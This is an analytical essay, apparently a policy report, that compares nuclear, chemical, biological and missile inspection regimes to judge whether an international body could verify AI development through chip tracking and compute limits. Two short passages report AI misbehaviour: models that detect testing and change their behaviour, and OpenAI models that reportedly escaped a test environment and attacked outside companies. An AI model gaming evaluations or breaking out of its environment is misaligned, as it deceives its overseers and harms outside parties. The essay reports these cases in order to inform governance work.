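The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, but gave it a different purpose. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear energy and promise not to use that help for weapons. The IAEA opened on this basis in 1957. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "much weaker" than the authority proposed in 1946. The IAEA did not take over national mines or reactors, and at first it inspected only the plants and material that states had agreed to place under safeguards.

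The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, they get access to civilian technology and some confidence that their neighbours are not building bombs either.

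The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it did not require the leading nuclear powers to stop building weapons. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, so they could agree on this while still competing with each other. The treaty also did not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors, though all five later offered the IAEA some access voluntarily.

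An AI treaty structured like the nuclear one would let the United States and China continue developing AI while inspectors checked everyone else. The two governments might well accept it, because each would like to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller rivals. But it would not limit the developers most likely to build dangerous models first. Baruch attempted to restrain the leaders, and the nuclear treaty's large membership is poor evidence that an AI body would succeed at that.

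Other countries might also refuse such an unequal bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five have not disarmed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed having them.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. During the 1980s it also ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that power stations and bombs use. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. They checked the declared material in certain buildings but had no routine right to inspect the others. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council imposed much stronger inspections.

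Governments responded by changing the rules, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model for the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must report on more activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces, soil or water to look for traces of secret work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force.

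The reform shows that an inspectorate can learn from a failure. But governments took six years after the Gulf War to agree on it, and it remains optional. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would repeat the original mistake, and governments might have less time to correct it.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six bombs in secret. As the Cold War ended and South African troops left Angola, President F. W. de Klerk decided that the bombs were doing more to isolate the country than to protect it and had them dismantled. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993.

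The IAEA then had to check that no bomb material was missing. Its inspectors compared years of plant records with the remaining uranium, examined the places where the bombs had been made, and interviewed people who had worked on them. They found no sign that the government had hidden anything. South Africa wanted the world to believe it had disarmed, so it gave the inspectors more access than the rules required. Critics suspect that the outgoing white government also did not want a government led by Nelson Mandela to inherit the weapons. South Africa had decided to give up its weapons before the inspections, which served to confirm that it had done so.

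North Korea did not want inspectors to learn the truth. It joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992. Analysis of samples then suggested that it had separated more plutonium, another bomb material, than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two suspicious waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. That agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

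Inspectors noticed North Korea's false declaration more than a decade before its first nuclear test, but other governments lacked a safe way to act on the warning. An attack could have started a war that would have devastated South Korea, and China opposed strong sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let any member leave with three months' notice if it believed extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. An AI treaty with a similar clause would need much more warning than the notice period gives, because a developer that already had the chips could begin a prohibited training run as soon as the notice expired.

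### Iran from the 2015 deal to the bombing

Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002. As Wasil recounts, the IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations and reported Iran to the Security Council, and the sanctions that followed led to negotiations. Under the 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its enrichment and admitted inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb after deciding to do so, to be about a year.

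The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, arguing that the deal gave Iran too much and lacked adequate inspections. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and reduced the inspectors' access in 2021. By June 2025 it had 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). Power stations usually need less than 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026), in *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*, report that Iran may have enough highly enriched uranium for as many as ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

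Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States later joined the attacks. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but afterwards the agency no longer knew where the uranium was. Inspectors returned that year to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025) but not to the bombed ones. In March 2026 the agency told its board that it could no longer give assurances that Iran had not diverted the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026).

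Iran's second war with the United States began on 28 February 2026. An interim agreement in June provided for IAEA supervision of Iran's nuclear material. Iran's foreign ministry said no inspections were planned at the bombed sites, but the next day the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections were "going to happen". The agreement soon broke down. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), blames the United States for resuming its attacks three weeks after the agreement was signed.

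In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran replied that it had no guarantee that the United States, which sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would not use inspectors' findings for further attacks.

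Iran's argument resembles the Soviet fear of 1946, but it is stronger because Iran has actually been attacked. It does not entirely excuse Iran, which could at least tell the agency where the uranium is, and Grossi says there is no technical obstacle to access. But other governments will have noticed that Iran's plants were bombed even though they had been declared and inspected. A government asked to declare its largest AI data centres to an international body may worry that the information would help an attacker choose targets.

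### Brundage's lessons from Iran

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, supports an "IAEA for AI" but thinks Iran shows its limits. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that such a body would need access to the main data centres and credibility with nearly every government. He thought the IAEA largely had comparable access and credibility in Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. Inspectors can establish facts, but they can't tell governments how to respond to a country that will not follow the rules.

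Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran was enriching far more easily than they could find out whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. Similarly, an AI inspectorate might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand. It might also fail to notice that a company had turned off an important safety feature because it was slowing down automated research.

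Breakout times could be much shorter for AI than for nuclear weapons. A breakout time of a year lets diplomats negotiate, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, though he does not claim to know. Other dangerous activities, such as a large training run, may take months, so a cap on compute would leave more time to respond than a rule about how companies use their existing models.

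His assumption about credibility looks weaker now than when he wrote. Najafi accuses the agency of "politically influenced reporting", though he also relies on its record, saying it never reported the diversion of even one gram. Brundage himself considers it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. If so, Iran's case is also evidence that a good agreement can work until a powerful member leaves.

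### Why do so few countries have the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Supporters of an AI treaty often credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors for this limited spread, but there are other explanations.

Many rich countries that could have built a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, rely on American protection instead. In the 1970s the United States also pushed two of its allies, South Korea and Taiwan, to end secret weapons work, partly by threatening to withdraw support they depended on. Cost is also an obstacle. Libya spent years buying enrichment equipment but had not built a working plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Deterrence works against newcomers as well as between existing nuclear powers, because a country that starts building a bomb may provoke an attack, or lead its neighbours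 to build their own, before it gains any protection.

Countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason not to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so counting its members is not enough to establish whether it worked. In 2016, political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each country already was to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the treaty helped, though no statistical correction can account for everything a government privately intended.

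The explanations also overlap. American pressure on South Korea was easier to justify once there was a treaty for it to join, and inspections in Japan reassured neighbours who might otherwise have wanted bombs of their own. But some of these forces would be weaker for AI. An ally under American protection has little need for a bomb, but it still wants advanced AI for its hospitals, factories and universities.

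### How diplomats dealt with sovereignty, secrecy and racing

Nuclear diplomats worked around the sovereignty objection by dropping the demand that states hand over their mines and plants, and asking for permission to inspect them instead. Almost every country without nuclear weapons agreed, which shows that states will sometimes let foreign officials examine a strategic industry. The nuclear powers gave up much less sovereignty, and the United States kept the right to exclude activities from inspection on national security grounds.

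Nuclear control worked around secrecy mostly by not sending inspectors to the most secret sites. Safeguards concentrate on nuclear material, and the five recognised nuclear powers can keep their weapons plants closed to inspectors. Where a government had a hidden programme or expected an attack, as in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, ordinary inspections failed for years at a time because of secrecy. South Africa overcame the problem, but only after it had given up the weapons it had been protecting.

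The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the period when a treaty could have prevented their large arsenals. Their stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. They agreed to limit their missiles only in the 1970s, when each could already destroy the other even after being attacked first. By then extra warheads added little, so they gave up less by accepting limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. If there is none, the leading countries may never reach a point where they think they would lose little by stopping.

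## What do chemical, biological and missile treaties show?

Chemical and missile inspectors got into some of the superpowers' weapons plants, while IAEA inspectors mostly stayed out of them. The chemical inspectors went into private factories as well. Governments spent six years drafting inspection rules for biological weapons, but the United States rejected them in 2001 and nothing has replaced them. Opponents of chemical, missile and biological inspections warned that inspectors would learn secrets and miss determined cheats, as critics of AI inspections do now.

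### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Manufacturers put thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but a weapons maker can easily turn it into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has to cover ordinary factories as well as arsenals. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses except as weapons, whereas industry makes some Schedule 3 chemicals in huge amounts. Companies declare what they produce above certain quantities, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants to verify these declarations.

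American chemical companies advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and later lobbied the Senate to approve it. They had a commercial reason to support it, because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. The main American trade association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The industry also wanted to distance itself from chemical weapons, because Western firms had sold Iraq materials for its programme in the 1980s.

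The companies could also limit what inspectors saw. Shiffrin's 1996 testimony for the Office of Legal Counsel describes facility agreements, which set out in detail how inspectors will behave at a particular plant. An owner can help prepare the agreement and observe the negotiations. The American rules also bar inspectors from seeing prices, sales data and personnel files, as far as the Convention allows.

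Inspectors rarely visit most chemical sites. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The American Chemical Society put the number of declared industrial sites at more than 5,000 in 2014. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 25 years, though they visit riskier sites more often. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, called the industry's cooperation vital when the organisation completed its 3,000th industry inspection.

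AI developers would gain no export market today by admitting international inspectors. Some already admit outside evaluators, but a treaty would probably need to offer developers a benefit comparable to the export markets that chemical companies got.

### Destroying the declared weapons

Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared chemical munition, an American one, on 7 July 2023. By then the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, the entire stockpile its members had declared. The United States and Russia had owned more than 90% of it. The work finished 11 years after the final deadline, but no other treaty has eliminated so large a stockpile of weapons under international inspection. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, considers the Chemical Weapons Convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties.

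The figure covers only what governments chose to declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared 26 sites, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it listed. But the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 other places may have been involved in the programme. After twelve years, inspectors had resolved only 7 of 26 questions about Syria's declaration.

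Syria also continued to use chemical weapons. Russia protected it in the Security Council, and in 2017 vetoed the renewal of a joint inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack. OPCW members then gave the organisation the power to identify the attackers in Syria. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with Russia and China opposed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The organisation had never punished a member in this way before, but the suspension did not make President Assad declare the missing weapons.

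That changed only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets had been found (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Members restored Syria's voting rights by consensus that July (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

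Inspectors can arrive too late even when a government is cooperating. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked Syria to leave the cylinders in place, but could not travel safely until January. When they arrived, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

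### What happens when a great power is accused

Russia declared and destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stockpile, but the United States believes it kept a secret programme. Dutch and German intelligence agencies found that Russia was increasingly using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine, according to a Moscow Times story reprinted by the Indian defence institute IDSA (2025). Russia called the accusations baseless and has made similar ones against Ukraine. OPCW experts confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the Convention bans in war, but they had no mandate to say who had used it.

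The organisation's staff cannot give themselves that mandate. The director-general, Fernando Arias, told members in March 2026 that the power to identify attackers applies only to Syria, and that it is up to members to decide whether to extend it to another country. He also said his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over alleged attacks in Sudan.

The members have done little. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, pointed out in February that they had asked Moscow for clarification but had not opened a formal investigation. Russia has failed three times in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council (Ukrinform, *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*), which is embarrassing but a weak deterrent.

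The organisation also depends on its members for money. Late payments forced it to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025, and Arias warned that it might not complete its industry inspections for 2026. In October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### The inspection nobody has requested

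The Convention provides for challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites. The accused state gets only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country and has no right to refuse, though it can manage what the inspectors see. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous request only if three quarters of its members agree within 12 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention in its early years but never asked for an inspection there. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead.

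Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence and may face a challenge in return. The accused state can also keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they arrive, which may give it time to hide evidence. If they then find nothing, it will claim that it has been cleared. Some diplomats think the possibility of a challenge deters cheating, but Syria had little to fear from a procedure that nobody used. An AI treaty that relied on states to accuse one another might have the same problem. Letting inspectors choose some undeclared sites themselves would avoid it, but would be harder to negotiate and, in the United States, harder to defend in court.

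### How the objections won on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and, as the Cato Institute notes, acknowledged at the time that nobody could verify compliance.

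The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

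Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly developing biological weapons too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Earlier inspections might have weakened one argument for the Soviet programme, though Soviet leaders could have wanted the weapons anyway.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 the draft required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would visit these sites, sometimes at random, and could investigate suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft and said that further changes could not fix it. American officials argued that the inspections would expose companies' confidential information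 and the country's defences against biological attack without catching cheats.

The American drug industry opposed random visits. An inspector who sees a chemical company's tanks and pipes has not acquired its product, but a drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, and a few stolen cells are enough to grow more. AI companies face the same problem with model weights.

The United States also had real defence secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study how it worked, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment. The government considered these projects defensive and therefore legal, but inspectors might have disagreed, and the findings would have been useful to anyone planning an attack.

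The strongest American objection was that inspections would miss cheating. A chemical arsenal weighs thousands of tonnes, but a vial of bacteria can grow into a military quantity within weeks, in the same tanks that make vaccines. Supporters of the protocol replied, probably correctly, that random visits would at least make a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide. The United States judged that this benefit did not justify the risks, and other governments did not go ahead without the United States.

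Twenty-five years later, negotiators are still discussing how to strengthen the treaty. On 7 December 2026, Guterres told them that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance and that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### How missile inspectors got into Soviet bases

The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for four decades because it regarded them as spying. In talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s, it offered at most three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. They settled in 1963 for a ban that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The missile agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

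In November 1981, President Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks two years later, when American missiles began arriving in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on the arms race and thought Soviet secrecy led other governments to assume the worst. In September 1986 his government accepted inspections of military exercises, the first time it had agreed to any on-site inspection of its forces on Soviet territory. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering more access than the Americans were willing to give.

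The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while inspectors watched. Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The American plant, in Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules. The Cato Institute says missile inspections, unlike biological ones, involve only government property and so raise few constitutional problems. The Utah plant is an exception, although Hercules depended on military contracts and had good reason to cooperate.

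The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, covered the long-range missiles and bombers that both countries valued most. An inspector would choose a missile, and its crew would open the nose and cover the warheads so that the inspector could count them without seeing how they were built. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year of the other's forces.

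Both missile treaties broke down. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, when both governments thought the work was finished. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and no inspectors remained to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, could build any number of these missiles.

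New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying it was absurd to admit American inspectors to bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. Iran now gives a similar reason for keeping the IAEA out. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades.

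### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the regimes. The entries for ease of counting and military value are rough judgements.

| Regime | Owners of inspected sites | Ease of counting | Military value | From proposal to inspection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Private companies and states | Easy for stockpiles, harder for secret production | Low for the superpowers | 13 years (US draft of 1984 to 1997) | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria cheated |
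| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Would have been private companies and states | Very hard | Low for the US, high for the Soviet Union | No inspections since 1972 | Large Soviet violation; protocol rejected in 2001 |
| **INF Treaty** | Mostly states | Easy | Moderate | Almost 7 years (1981 to 1988) | 2,692 missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 |
| **START and New START** | Mostly states | Easy | Very high | 13 years for START (1982 to 1995) | Large cuts; expired in 2026 |

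In the inspections that succeeded, inspectors could count or measure something without learning how to copy it. They could count missiles from outside and covered warheads from a few metres away, but nobody found a similar way to check microbes.

Those who had to admit inspectors also wanted something in return. Chemical companies wanted to keep their export markets, and Gorbachev wanted to remove American missiles that could hit Soviet command posts within about ten minutes of launch.

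Agreement is easier when a weapon has little value, but this cannot explain all four results. The United States had given up biological weapons three decades before it rejected the protocol, while both countries let inspectors count their strategic missiles, which were central to their defence. However, START left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither had to give up its ability to destroy the other.

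Four regimes are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly since anyone looking for a pattern already knows how each one ended. The three successes are also not independent. Negotiators completed all of them between 1987 and 1993, as the Cold War was ending, and Gorbachev's rise may explain them better than any feature of the weapons. Another American president might have accepted the biological protocol, which reached its final stage under one who distrusted arms control in general and withdrew from a treaty on missile defences within a year.

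Private companies make AI, as they make chemicals, but its military value may be as high as that of strategic missiles. None of these regimes covered a technology with both features. Chemical companies could support inspections without asking their governments to give up a weapon those governments badly wanted.

### Do the precedents help the case for an AI body?

Supporters of an international body often answer that governments have managed dangerous technologies before. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, who led the OPCW until 2018, argue that the world has governed risks ranging from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Robinson had already called for binding global rules in a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, because she did not think voluntary agreements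 between companies and a few countries were enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the IAEA and the OPCW as models for a system that could stop large training runs.

The record of chemical inspections supports part of this argument. International officials have inspected private factories for almost 30 years without ruining the industry, which many critics of AI inspections would have thought unlikely. Disease control is a weaker precedent. The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign that eradicated smallpox and donated much of the vaccine, but according to Alibek it later produced tonnes of the virus as a weapon.

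Wasil supports verified agreements on AI but doubts that these organisations prove such agreements would hold. He cites Russia's protection of Syria and the lack of an official OPCW investigation into Russia's own alleged attacks. A country as powerful as the United States or China could expect similar protection under an AI treaty.

Wasil expects compliance with such treaties to rise and fall over the decades, and thinks an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research rather than last forever. The INF inspections lasted 13 years and New START's lasted nine. If Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two, an AI treaty could be worthwhile without lasting that long.

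It would have to start much sooner, though. The INF Treaty took almost seven years to get from the first proposal to the first inspection, and in June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might be designing their own successors within two years.

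## Can AI production be inspected as uranium is?

IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and missile inspectors could count warheads. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say that AI production involves nothing similar to inspect, while supporters point to the specialised chips that large training runs need.

### The case against the comparison

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and these leave distinctive traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. AI is mostly software with uses throughout society, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights. Afina and Lewis would prefer staged approval of AI products, as for American medicines, and an international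 scientific body like the one on climate change.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. The essay accepts that chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but notes that smugglers already take them to China and that Chinese companies may learn to make their own. It also argues that even a crude first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. If so, negotiators have no obvious place to draw a line between permitted and prohibited models.

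Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, raises a political objection. States acted together on nuclear weapons because they agreed about the threat, but in June 2023 nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. The evidence of danger has grown since then. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked outside companies. But that was far from a global catastrophe, and governments still disagree about how likely one is.

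Copying is a harder problem for inspection, because no inspectorate could find every copy of a published model or check every change made to it. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that people can run smaller ones on their own computers. Adapting a published model can also take very little compute.

### Why a model's abilities are hard to measure

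Laboratories in different countries can measure the same uranium sample and agree on how enriched it is. The IAEA also uses a fixed figure, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb.

Tests of AI models go out of date. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so honest scores cannot rise much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting them. Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can also detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, a problem that giving inspectors the weights and training logs does not solve.

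Perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI proposed for its capability limits, might be more stable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should measure it after pretraining and use it to compare their models. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time models were starting to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options.

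OpenAI and Anthropic each measure perplexity on their own private code, so their scores are not comparable. An international body could fix that by keeping one secret test for everyone, but the test would still miss gains from training after the stage that perplexity measures. In his reply, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both score about 0.904 but are rated 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index.

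*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a group that tests AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone. Much of the progress in AI comes from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

### Counting chips instead

But compute has practical advantages for an inspector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three: large training runs need equipment and power that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the best chips, and engineers can count operations.

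The chips also come from very few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Uranium is mined in more than a dozen countries, so in this respect the AI supply chain is easier to watch. The AI Frontiers essay is therefore too quick to say that AI has no input that governments can control, although it may be right that this control is temporary.

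Ownership is concentrated too. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover roughly 90% of the world total.

Researchers have already traced many of the chips from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It found the buildings that house only 15% of them, but it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a hundred times as many as a developer would need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Governments can demand company records, so they should be able to trace more chips than researchers can, but they would have to trace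 nearly all of the last million to leave too few for a developer to reach that total in a month.

Chips can be smuggled when there is no register of them. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. This is a tiny share of the world's stock, but enough to matter if a treaty set a low cap.

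### How inspectors would follow the chips

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three tasks.

1. Locating existing chips. Owners would declare what they have. Governments would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use, satellite images and reports from whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.
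2. Tracking new chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. Factories that they could not monitor would have to stop production. If tracking worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.
3. Checking use. Inspectors would first establish whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They could compare a declared training run with the data centre's power use and network traffic, and repeat samples of the computation to see whether they got the same result. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

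The tasks involved in inspecting AI production resemble nuclear safeguards. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She rated a shared database of public information highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission, and voluntary reporting by developers moderately feasible. She gave a low rating to full hardware inventories, the closest match to the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, because no organisation has the power to require them. This prevents inventories from starting now, but it is not an argument against creating a body with that power.

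Finding undeclared sites is the weakest part of the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them, but are much less reliable for smaller ones. The figure comes from a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

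### Where to set the limit

The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and a plan by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The last column of the table shows how long 10,000 chips would take to reach each limit, at the speed assumed earlier.

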